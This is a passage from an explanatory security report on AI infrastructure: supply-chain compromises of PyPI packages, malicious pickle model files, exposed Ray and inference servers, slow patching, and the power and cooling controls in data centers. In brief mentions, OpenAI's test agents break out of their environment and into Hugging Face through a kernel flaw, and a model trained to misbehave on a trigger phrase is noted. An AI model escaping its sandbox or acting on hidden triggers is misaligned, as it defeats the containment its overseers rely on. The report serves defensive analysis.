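The startup file also exposed the attack by accidentally causing Python to start copies of itself without end, which crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI research company, according to Integrity360. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how, after the team reported the problem, hundreds of bots filled the public discussion with spam and someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned".

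#### How long it lasted

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromised package was available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is more credible because PyPI received the first user report 79 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM advised everyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, so about 46% of the installations in that period fetched a bad version. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations take the newest release. The number of victims is probably smaller than the number of downloads, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

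Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it listed exact package versions. Three days later, the same campaign compromised telnyx, a communications company's package, for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

The data stolen in March surfaced in August. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that the company was breached, since the record of a customer's Salesforce password would also include Salesforce's domain.

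### Three more compromises in 2026

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals developers' publishing passwords and attackers use them to infect the next package. On April 30, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for organizing training code. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the releases came 13 minutes apart and that the malware stole credentials, then used them to republish other projects with malicious code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) contains the advisory from the library's maintainers, who had not found the cause of the compromise when they last updated it in May.

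#### LiteLLM again

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments and stronger checks, and began signing its container images. On October 21, attackers used the new pipeline to publish another malicious version, 1.107.0.

LiteLLM told users that the attackers had apparently stolen login tokens for the GitHub accounts of three of its engineers. The attackers used one account to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records of the work. A rule requiring a second person to approve each release gave no protection, because the attackers controlled that person's account too.

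LiteLLM believes the tokens came from the logs of its own internal copy of LiteLLM, which was exposed to the internet. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in its traffic with the model, and a gateway that logs this traffic also stores the token. LiteLLM suspects, but has not confirmed, that the attackers got into the internal copy through a recently patched flaw.

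Security companies noticed the malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian news report *LiteLLM compromesso*, but it stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes. Some container images were available for over two and a half hours.

Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analyze the malware for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. The malware again used Python's startup files, stole credentials, and could load more code from a remote server. An engineer who started Python to check a suspect machine would have set it off.

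#### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's package for building AI agents was compromised next, on November 17. PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attackers uploaded another, which stayed up for about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour. Over the full 39 minutes, that rate gives about 190, still far below the LiteLLM figure.

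This malware also requested new access tokens from cloud services, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). Replacing the passwords stored on a machine does not cancel tokens the attacker has obtained this way. The security company StepSecurity saw only the requests and could not confirm that any service had issued a token.

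### Model files that run code

A model file can contain executable code as well as weights. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include fetching a function by name and calling it with values from the file. Normally the function arranges bytes into a grid of weights, but an attacker can substitute one that runs an operating-system command. Python runs the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The weights may still work perfectly, so testing the model may not reveal the attack.

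In February 2025, Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that contained pickle files. Loading either one would have given a remote machine command-line access to the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had missed both, partly because the files used an unusual type of compression. The pickle files were also deliberately broken just after the malicious instruction. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so the attack would have run before Python reached the error, but the scanner failed on the error.

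Zanki found the files during ReversingLabs' own checks and reported them on January 20. Hugging Face removed them within a day. He knew of no victims. PyTorch's normal loading function could not open the files, so he thought they were more likely a test than a working attack.

#### Counting bad models

The available counts of unsafe model files are mostly counts of scanner warnings, not confirmed attacks. Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's models, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories. Scanners flag unusual functions, which many harmless models also use. JFrog, a competitor, claimed in 2025 that over 96% of the warnings on the site were false alarms, but also that it had found 25 malicious models other scanners had missed. Both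 companies sell scanning, and each one's figures support its own sales argument.

Model file scanners miss attacks for two main reasons. Many check for a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can use one that isn't listed. They may also read a file differently from the program that will load it. In 2025, JFrog reported that Picklescan, a widely used scanner, failed to scan an archive with a damaged checksum that PyTorch would still open.

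#### Safer ways to load a model

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads only pickle files that use functions on a short permitted list. This is safer than searching for dangerous functions, but earlier versions of the same restricted mode had a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) that let a file run code anyway. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loading rules rejected 15% of those. Users who need a rejected model have a reason to turn the protection off.

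Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem because its files contain no code to run. Each file begins with a list of each table's name, size and position, and the rest is raw numbers. A safetensors file can still hold a model that someone trained to misbehave when it receives a certain phrase. Some models also come with separate Python files that the user has to run, and the format doesn't make those safe.

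### Serving and scheduling tools

#### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source tool that spreads Python programs across many machines, and companies use it for training and inference. Anyone who can reach its job interface can submit a program, which Ray runs without requiring a password. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed the vulnerability report (CVE-2023-48022) because it regarded this as a design choice and expects customers to run Ray on a closed network. As a result, operators who relied on lists of confirmed flaws could easily miss the danger.

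Many operators expose Ray clusters to the internet. In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed ShadowRay, a campaign that had been running for at least seven months. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers had mined cryptocurrency on them and gained access to database passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts. On some clusters, they could also have altered or copied customers' models and data.

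Oligo found another campaign in November 2025, which it traced back to September 2024. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, although such counts can include researchers' decoys. Infected clusters searched for others to infect, and the attackers limited how much processing power their mining programs used so that operators would not notice. Ray added optional token authentication in November 2025.

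#### Triton and vLLM

Other serving tools had flaws that attackers could exploit through ordinary requests. Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the torchtriton package, runs models and answers requests for them. In August 2025, Wiz described three flaws that together let an outsider without a password take over the server. A very large request produced an error message that included the name of a private block of memory. Triton also let users name a block of memory for sharing data, but did not check whether that block was one of its own private ones. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name, read and change the server's internal data, and then run code. Wiz reported the flaws in May 2025 and Nvidia patched them in August. Wiz described no attacks that had used them.

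Pickle also caused a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running language models (CVE-2025-32444). In one configuration, vLLM servers exchanged data as pickle files over network connections that accepted files, including malicious ones, from any machine that could reach them. In November 2025, Oligo found similar code in several inference tools, including Nvidia's and Meta's, and traced it to developers copying code from one project to another. Each project needs its own fix, and operators then have to update each tool separately.

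### When a distributor or provider is breached

Operators who check their downloads still depend on the site that supplies them. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached internal datasets and service credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean.

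Companies that never download a model are exposed too. Many send their prompts to an inference provider, which runs open models on GPUs it may rent from a neocloud. Some buy through a marketplace that chooses the provider, so they may not know which provider or neocloud handles their prompts. SemiAnalysis calls a failure to separate tenants at such a provider "a supply chain attack" on its customers, because an attacker could read their prompts or put malicious commands into the answers that programming assistants act on.

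In LiteLLM's October incident, an assistant's traffic included login tokens that the engineers had not meant to send, which shows how much prompts may reveal. A customer can limit the damage by requiring approval before the assistant runs a command and by running the assistant on a machine without valuable credentials. Signatures do not help here, because each answer is new and the customer has no trusted copy to compare it with.

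### Which defenses would have stopped which attack

The table compares common defenses with five of the incidents. It assumes that the operator had the defense in place before the attack.

| Defense | torchtriton | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Zanki's models | ShadowRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Three-day wait before new releases | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
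| Private mirror of approved files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers models | No |
| Checking signatures | No, nothing to check | Yes, if the package had been signed | Only by checking the source as well | No | No |
| Software bill of materials | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | No | Shows Ray, but not its exposure |
| Safetensors only | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on network connections | Only if they cover DNS | Stops the theft | Stops the theft | Stops remote control | Yes, if they block incoming ones |

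Pinning exact versions takes the least effort of these measures. A lock file lists each package with its hash, and the installer refuses any file that does not match. Engineers can similarly request a container image by its hash instead of by a label such as "latest", which the October attackers pointed at their own image. A lock file protects only against releases published after it was created, so an engineer who creates one during an attack can lock in the malware.

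PyPI recommends a waiting period for this reason. The March release was live for 152 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so a company that rebuilds its software once a day at a random time with the newest packages had about an 11% chance of installing it, and one that rebuilds hourly was certain to. A three-day wait would have kept it out in both cases, but it would not have stopped torchtriton, which went unnoticed for about five days. Waiting also delays security updates, so those need an exception.

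A private mirror goes further, because machines can install only what staff have approved. Staff have to check every update, however, and an inadequate check can let malware through. For example, staff who approved LiteLLM 1.107.0 after reading its source code on GitHub would still have let in the malware.

The protection a signature gives depends on what it covers. In March, the attackers uploaded files without using LiteLLM's pipeline, so a signature that only the pipeline could make would have exposed them. In October, they used the pipeline to build, sign and publish code from a lookalike repository, according to LiteLLM's own account, cited in Neely (2026), *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*. The signature was genuine, but the build record for the container image named the source as "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". A person might well have missed the hyphen, but an automatic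 rule that compared the two names would have rejected the image.

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, including those that other packages brought in. It would have helped companies respond to these attacks, though it would not have blocked any of them. Many companies had LiteLLM only because another AI tool required it, and without a list they had to search every machine. Companies also need a record of which passwords each machine held, so they know which to replace.

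Network limits are the only measure in the table that can help against all five incidents, and they can also work against attacks nobody has seen before. They suit training jobs well because, once the data is in the storage zone, a job needs to reach only the other nodes, the storage and perhaps one or two outside services, so an operator can block everything else. Developers' laptops and build systems, where much of this malware ran, need to reach many more destinations. The October malware checked GitHub every hour for instructions, and few software companies could block GitHub.

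## Why known vulnerabilities stay unpatched

Waiting a few days before installing a new release keeps out many tampered ones, but security fixes can't wait that long because attackers can read about the flaw too. Most of the GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tested in 2026 installed updates on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Its testers worked from public descriptions of flaws, some of them more than three years old.

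### Who knows about a flaw, and when

The container-toolkit flaw that Wiz demonstrated in 2025, listed as CVE-2025-23266 in a public catalog of software flaws, took about two months to go from a private report to a public fix. The table shows the usual stages for a flaw in an Nvidia product, with this flaw's dates where known.

| Stage | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Report (May 2025) | A researcher tells Nvidia privately | The researcher and Nvidia |
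| Embargo | Nvidia confirms the flaw and prepares a fix | Also the companies in its early-notice program |
| Bulletin and fixed version (July 2025) | Nvidia publishes the flaw's severity and the version that fixes it | Everyone, including attackers and small providers |
| Installation | Each operator or tenant updates its own machines | Everyone, and a tenant can often check whether its provider has updated |

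Providers in the early-notice program can prepare and test an update before the bulletin appears. A small provider outside the program learns of the flaw on the same day as attackers, and only if somebody there reads the bulletin. If it needs a week to test the update, its customers are exposed for a week longer than those of a provider that tested during the embargo.

Nvidia's published policy says that the company notifies customers through bulletins or "targeted communications", but doesn't say who receives the targeted ones. Nvidia normally publishes a bulletin once enough updates or workarounds exist, but doesn't guarantee a deadline or a fix for every flaw. It may publish a notice before the patches are complete if attacks seem likely or a flaw has already attracted attention.

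Joining a chip vendor's program may not be hard. SemiAnalysis reports that Vultr, a cloud company, joined Nvidia's program after SemiAnalysis suggested it, and that Vultr's questions to AMD seem to have led AMD to set up its own program.

Kubernetes has a separate embargo process. Nvidia (2026) requires the cloud providers it rents from to take part in this process or be trying to join. They must also patch their managed Kubernetes service before a flaw becomes public, without breaking the embargo. Providers can do this for the control plane, which customers can't inspect. Patching early is riskier on a node where the tenant is an administrator, because the tenant could work out the flaw by comparing the new files with the old ones.

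SemiAnalysis calls 90-day embargoes standard, but reports that AMD held one researcher to 124 days over a flaw that let attackers run code remotely on AMD systems.

No vendor bulletin covers mistakes in a provider's own setup, so the provider depends on outsiders to report them. Together is the only neocloud SemiAnalysis knows of that pays for such reports. The others offer a contact address at best.

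### Why installation is slow in a cluster

Several parties often have to patch the same cluster. Nvidia's March 2026 bulletins covered training libraries, the Triton inference server and firmware for its B300 systems, according to VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM*. Tenants usually install the libraries and providers install the firmware.

| What needs the fix | Who usually installs it | What has to stop |
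|---|---|---|
| Training and inference libraries | Tenant | The tenant's own job |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Provider, or a tenant with its own system image | Usually nothing, since the next container to start uses the new version |
| GPU driver | Provider or tenant | Every program using the node's GPUs |
| Linux kernel | Provider or tenant | The whole node, unless a live patch exists |
| GPU, network-card or UEFI firmware | Provider | Usually the whole node |

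A provider can't always update the software on its own machines. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to accept operating-system images that tenants supply, and to let tenants replace the provider's GPU drivers. The provider can offer a patched image, but a tenant may keep using the old one because the tenant's code works on it.

Software versions also have to match. Each CUDA release needs a minimum driver version, and the driver has to work with the Linux kernel. The software that connects nodes to high-speed storage has to work with the kernel too, and Nvidia requires specific versions of it for particular kernels. Replacing the kernel to fix one flaw can therefore mean rebuilding and retesting the GPU, network and storage drivers together.

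Before an update that stops a node, the operator has to drain it by giving it no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish. That could take weeks if the node is part of a long training run, unless the run is stopped and restarted from a checkpoint. Nvidia's terms give the tenant a deadline to begin the maintenance itself or hand the machine back. Tenants may be able to postpone, and a provider can shorten the deadline in an emergency. In racks where NVLink joins several servers, removing one for an update also means reconfiguring those links.

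### A 1,000-node update

Suppose a provider updates 1,000 nodes in batches of 50, and each batch takes two hours to drain, update, restart and test. That makes 20 batches, so the work takes 40 hours if nothing fails. If one node in each batch doesn't come back online and staff spend an hour repairing it before they continue, the work takes 60 hours.

The wait before an update starts is usually much longer than the update itself. A bulletin that comes out at a random point in a 30-day cycle waits 15 days on average, while the table assumes that an update takes 40 hours once it starts.

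| When updates start | Average time until the last node is fixed | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 16.7 days | 31.7 days |
| Every 7 days | 5.2 days | 8.7 days |
| One day after each bulletin | 2.7 days | 2.7 days |

Updating in batches keeps 95% of the cluster available, which works well when each node does separate work, such as answering users' questions. But a training job that needs all 1,000 nodes would have to stop for the full 40 hours. With eight accelerators per node at $2 an hour each, that idle time would cost $640,000. Updating all the nodes at once would cost only $32,000, but a faulty update would then disable the whole cluster, so a careful operator would try it on a few spare nodes first.

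### What the version checks found

SemiAnalysis compares the software on each cluster with a list of minimum safe versions, which it updates daily from vendors' bulletins. Only a handful of the neoclouds it tested had an automated system for following such bulletins.

The clearest failure was the toolkit flaw, which was still exploitable at several providers in 2026 although Nvidia had fixed it in July 2025. Long training runs don't easily explain the delay, because updating the toolkit normally doesn't interrupt running jobs. The provider whose tenants shared a Kubernetes cluster running software over two years old took months to fix the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following the product's own advice.

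Good ratings did not guarantee current software. Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates Gold, passed checks of CUDA, Docker, network-card firmware and runc (the program that starts containers), but its GPU driver was too old in both the Slurm and the Kubernetes environments that SemiAnalysis tested. An unnamed Bronze-rated provider failed all four checks that Azure passed. It ran Docker 29.1.3, although version 29.5.1 had fixed a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as the host's administrator.

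An old version number doesn't prove that a machine is vulnerable. Nvidia's *Vulnerability Response* warns that scanners may flag a component that Nvidia or Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu Linux, has already patched, or a flaw that nobody can exploit in that product. The toolkit result is much stronger evidence than Azure's driver version, because the testers' code ran on the host.

AI developers fall behind on patches too. When OpenAI's test agents broke out of their environment in July 2026, one flaw they used was in the Linux kernel. OpenAI said the flaw was public and recent, and SemiAnalysis guesses it was one published on May 23, about six weeks earlier.

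Lava Labs ranks slow patching and embargo gaps last of its ten risks. According to SecurityWeek, it considers them the easiest to detect and fix, and the least likely to cause a catastrophic compromise of tenants. The audit supports the claim about detection, since a version check takes minutes. But old software helped enable the attack between customers on the shared Kubernetes cluster.

### How quickly attackers act

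Guo and Tomlinson write in their draft for NIST that the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018", but they give no unit. Their source is Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created, according to Tom's Hardware.

The drop of more than 1,000 can't be in days, because Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* puts the 2018 mean at 830 days. The draft probably means that the time became more than 1,000 times shorter, but whether that is true depends on when the site was checked. Three sources give the site's 2026 mean as it stood at different times: jericho's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a personal wiki's entry of the same name, and Gerlach's *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (2026).

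| Reading of the 2026 mean | Source | Times shorter than in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 days (March) | jericho | About 525 |
| 2.4 days (May) | Zero Day Clock's methodology page | About 350 |
| 9 hours (May) | The wiki | About 2,200 |
| −23 hours (August) | Gerlach | No meaningful ratio |

A negative mean indicates that attacks typically began before disclosure. The figure is unstable partly because it is based on few cases. The methodology page lists 44 flaws for 2026, compared with 483 for 2025.

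The method also exaggerates the fall at both ends. CISA started its catalog of exploited flaws in November 2021. If attackers used a flaw in June 2018, the month it became public, and only the catalog gives a date, the recorded gap is more than three years. Zero Day Clock uses another database to find earlier dates where it can. At the other end, a flaw published in January 2026 could have a gap of at most about four months in a calculation made in May. Flaws from 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 will raise the 2026 mean.

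jericho, who works on a competing commercial database, adds that the date in the CVE catalog is often not the date of disclosure. If a company publishes a warning, attacks begin, and only then does the CVE entry appear, the flaw looks as if attackers had used it before anyone knew. The competing database counts 89 such "zero-days" for 2024, and Zero Day Clock counts 320. The site has also defined its measure inconsistently, sometimes using the first confirmed attack and sometimes the first working exploit.

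Other evidence shows a smaller change in the same direction. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that, for serious flaws that attackers used, the median time from publication to an entry in CISA's catalog fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. This comparison is more reliable because the catalog existed in both years, although an entry can appear well after the first attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that attackers used almost 30% of the exploited flaws VulnCheck identified in 2025 on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 24%. A VulnCheck researcher cautioned that some of these flaws were already public.

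Faster patching can't stop attacks that come before the fix, but it matters for most of the remaining 70%. On a 30-day cycle, the last node in the 1,000-node example gets its fix after 16.7 days on average, more than three times Rapid7's median. Many organizations take longer. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) projects an average repair time of 55 days for 2026, though this is an extrapolation on a personal website.

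Attackers never use most flaws. Zero Day Clock's data cover only about 1.5% of published CVEs, and none of these figures is specific to GPU software. According to a security briefing quoted in the wiki, faster exploitation has not yet caused a proportional rise in damage, because many of the worst recent incidents began with stolen passwords, deception or supply-chain attacks. A provider can't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose, but it can treat any flaw in CISA's catalog as urgent.

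### Do AI models find more flaws?

AI developers say their models have changed the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos model has reportedly found thousands, many previously unknown. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic works with selected organizations to find flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. SemiAnalysis points out that the companies making these claims also sell AI models or security products.

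If the claims are right, one might expect more published CVEs. SemiAnalysis counted CVEs by quarter for the Nvidia GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and saw no general increase. The Linux kernel was on course for a record number in August 2026, but its June count was close to the long-run median, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

Members of Project Glasswing were the exception. Their CVE counts rose significantly more from the year before than those of organizations outside the project, and the result held when SemiAnalysis used other comparison groups. SemiAnalysis cautions that members may want to publicize their fixes to show that they belong to the project. It also ran many tests that found nothing, so this result could be due to chance.

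It also found a rising number of CVEs across Nvidia's and AMD's AI software, but suggests that rapid code changes and heavier use explain this better than AI bug-hunting. AI-written code may also have added some of the flaws.

CVE counts are a poor measure of discovery, however. The wiki reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found 271 flaws with Mythos and that only three warranted CVEs. Google's Chrome team says AI agents have greatly increased its bug fixes, and one of the flaws they found had been in the code for 13 years. Human reviewers may also have a backlog, which would delay publication. The laboratories could therefore be right about discoveries even though SemiAnalysis sees little change in CVEs. The counts do measure how many published flaws operators have to deal with, and that number has clearly risen only for some software.

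### What this means for embargoes

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, has written that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", because other people can run the same models on the same code. He considers handling such bugs on private lists a waste of time.

His argument depends on how often attackers find the same flaw independently. If the chance of this is q per day, the chance that an attacker finds it during an embargo of T days is

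P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

If q is 0.1%, a 90-day embargo carries a 9% risk. If better models raised q to 1%, the risk would be 60%, and shortening the embargo to 14 days would cut it to 13%. These illustrative rates show why better models are a reason to shorten embargoes, but a shorter embargo leaves the vendor less time to write and test a fix.

If rediscovery is common, small providers have the most to lose from a long embargo, because an attacker may find the flaw before they know it exists. Admitting more providers would help them, but each new member could leak the flaw. If AI has done little to make rediscovery more common, long embargoes remain reasonable and the main problem is that too few small providers belong to the programs. SemiAnalysis reports the view that AI makes embargo programs irrelevant, but still advises neoclouds to join Nvidia's. Joining makes sense either way, because providers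 outside the program get no early notice while it exists.

### Shortening the exposure

The cheapest improvement is automated version monitoring, in which a program can check every node against vendors' bulletins each day and alert staff when a version is out of date. SemiAnalysis's free tool does this for software that a customer can see, but the provider needs its own inventory for firmware on management controllers and switches. Staff also have to deal with false alarms. Nvidia publishes machine-readable VEX documents that identify which scanner warnings don't apply to its containers.

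Monitoring does not install patches. SemiAnalysis says the best cloud providers deploy them with the same system they use to set up new clusters, so that updates are routine. Nvidia requires its partners to automate security patches for the Kubernetes control plane and to restore firmware to a known good state between tenants. With a one-year lease, though, a partner may not have to restore the firmware for a year.

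Operators can also install updates during interruptions that would happen anyway. If each server breaks down once every five years, a job on 1,000 servers has to recover about every 44 hours. An operator who has already tested an urgent update could install it on all the nodes during one of these stops, adding about two hours to the delay.

Live patching replaces individual functions in a running Linux kernel, so the node doesn't have to restart. It suits small kernel fixes for which the Linux distributor supplies a live patch. It usually can't replace the GPU driver or firmware, and it doesn't update the libraries in a tenant's container.

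Layered isolation limits what an attacker can do before a flaw is patched. At the providers with the old toolkit, for example, the code that escaped the container was still inside a virtual machine. Extra layers don't protect against flaws in components beneath them, such as the management controller or network card.

A provider that relies on such a barrier may never install the fix. Nvidia's terms guard against this by distinguishing mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit, from remediation, which removes it. If the provider accepts the remaining risk, an authorized person must record the reasons, the protections in place and the date the decision expires.

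## Power and cooling control systems

Patching schedules usually cover servers and network equipment. Data centers also have computers that open circuit breakers, charge batteries and set the speed of coolant pumps, and NIST's draft leaves these computers to separate work. Bloomberg Government quotes Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at FTI Consulting, who warns that people overlook cooling, fire-suppression and access-control systems. He says an attacker who compromised them could "essentially shut down all those computers". Tenants can also strain the power equipment without access to its controllers, by making many GPUs start and stop work at the same time.

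### The computers that run the building

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as pumps and valves. A building management system collects readings from many controllers and lets staff change their settings from a screen.

| Equipment | What its controller does | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
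| Switchboards and power panels | Measures the load, and on some models opens and closes breakers | Cut power to a hall, or hide an overload |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Switches between the grid and batteries | Drop the load or damage the batteries |
| Power distribution unit in a rack | Turns outlets on and off | Turn off servers |
| Coolant distribution unit | Sets pump speeds and valves | Stop the flow to the GPUs |
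| Fans and chillers | Keeps air and water at a set temperature | Let the hall warm up |

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Power passes from main switchboards of about 3 MW through smaller ones to panels of up to 197.5 kW, which feed the racks. Software polls the power and cooling equipment as often as every three seconds over the industrial protocols Modbus, BACnet and OPC-UA. The basic forms of Modbus and BACnet accept commands without checking who sent them, so anyone who reaches the network can often operate the equipment. OPC-UA can authenticate senders and encrypt traffic.

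In many buildings, staff can access the building management system from office computers, and maintenance firms can access it from outside. A stolen office password may then be enough to reach the cooling pumps. At Meta, the building's power readings also affect the GPUs. A program called Dimmer averages the readings over seven seconds and lowers the GPUs' power limits when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its capacity. This is fast enough because a main switchboard's breaker tolerates 1.2 times its rated load for about 45 seconds.

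If an attacker made these power readings too high, Dimmer would slow the GPUs on that part of the power supply, and a synchronous training job runs at the speed of its slowest GPU. If the attacker made them too low, the load could rise until a breaker tripped. Each server returns to a safe power limit if Dimmer's regular signal stops, but this doesn't help if the signal continues and is based on false readings. These possibilities follow from the design and are not reported incidents.

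### How quickly a rack overheats

If heat has nowhere to go, the time before a rack gets too hot is roughly

t = m c ΔT / P

where m is the mass of coolant, c the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree (4.2 kJ for water), ΔT the rise the chips can tolerate, and P the heat output.

Suppose a rack with 72 GPUs has 100 kg of water in its cooling loop, and the water can warm by 20°C before it reaches its limit. At up to 1.2 kW each, the GPUs give off about 86 kW, so if the loop stops shedding heat while the pumps keep running, the water reaches that limit in about 98 seconds. An 8 kW rack of ordinary servers with the same amount of water and the same temperature margin would have more than 17 minutes. If the pumps stop, only the water and metal next to each chip can absorb its heat. With 0.1 kg of water and 1 kg of copper per GPU, the same 20°C rise takes about 13 seconds.

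These are estimates from basic physics, and the real time depends on the rack. GPUs slow down when they get hot, and they shut down before they are damaged if their protection works, so a cooling attack is more likely to halt a training job than to destroy the chips. But a technician can't reach the pump in 13 seconds, so the response has to be automatic. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed could slow the pumps just enough to make the GPUs throttle, which would look like a worn pump.

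### Known flaws and attacks

Power and cooling products have had weaknesses similar to those of BMCs. In 2022 the security company Cyble found more than 20,000 data-center management systems on the public internet, some with factory passwords. The same year, Armis disclosed three flaws in APC's Smart-UPS battery units, and its researchers remotely made one go up in smoke. In 2023 Trellix found nine flaws in CyberPower's data-center management software and Dataprobe's remotely controlled power units. An intruder could use the flaws to cut power to servers. In May 2025 CISA warned of two flaws in network cards for Vertiv's Liebert equipment, which includes cooling units. One let attackers bypass the login, and the other could let them run code.

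CISA and the US Energy Department warned in March 2022 that intruders were getting into internet-connected UPS devices, often with factory passwords. American Security Project reports that hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into PLCs at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 and forced staff to run the system by hand. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water. Attackers could plausibly disrupt a data center through its utility, since a medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons of water a year for cooling.

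None of these intrusions was at an AI data center. The confirmed attack on AI-capable sites that American Security Project reports was physical. Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026.

### Why power demand swings

The GPUs in a training job compute at the same time, then exchange gradients at the same time. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from a large job on H100 GPUs. A GPU can draw close to its maximum power while computing and fall close to idle power while communicating. The cycle takes about a second in some jobs and tens of seconds in others. Most of the energy in the swings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

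These frequencies matter because parts of a power grid have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Regions joined by long transmission lines oscillate at less than 1 Hz, and neighboring power plants at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. Turbine shafts have natural frequencies from about 7 Hz up, and prolonged resonance can crack them. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off a growing oscillation with swings of about 200 MW. The oscillation stopped only after the plant disconnected, but it caused no serious disruption.

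If a 100 MW cluster falls to 40% of its load when its GPUs stop computing, it sheds 60 MW at once and draws it again when the next cycle begins. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) makes it possible to convert this swing into a number of GPUs. An H100 that drops from 700 W to about 100 W reduces demand on the grid by 667 W, including power supply losses, so 60 MW is the swing of about 90,000 H100s. A whole site's load may fall by a smaller share, because pumps, fans and storage keep running.

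There is better evidence of damage to data centers than to grids. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected, even without an attack.

A sudden disconnection of many sites could be worse for the grid than the swings. According to a news item on Slashdot, a May 2026 report from the Texas grid operator identified four groups of large users that could each drop more than 5,000 MW of demand after certain faults. That is over 80 times the swing in the example, but the figure comes from simulations.

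### What a hostile tenant could do

In July 2026, The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) reported that a customer could disturb the grid with "nothing but a rented GPU", but warned that the most alarming figures were simulated. The attack in the underlying study, *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), requires far more than one GPU.

The attacker is an ordinary customer who runs a program that alternates between heavy work and almost none. In the laboratory, this switched a GPU's power draw up to 6,000 times a second. The target is a small local grid that gets most of its electricity through inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid but have no heavy spinning parts to steady it. Server power supplies add to the instability because they draw constant power, so when the voltage falls, they take more current and pull it down further. Ji and colleagues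 confirmed the constant draw on about 100 GPUs, where voltage steps of more than 10% changed the power draw by only about 1%.

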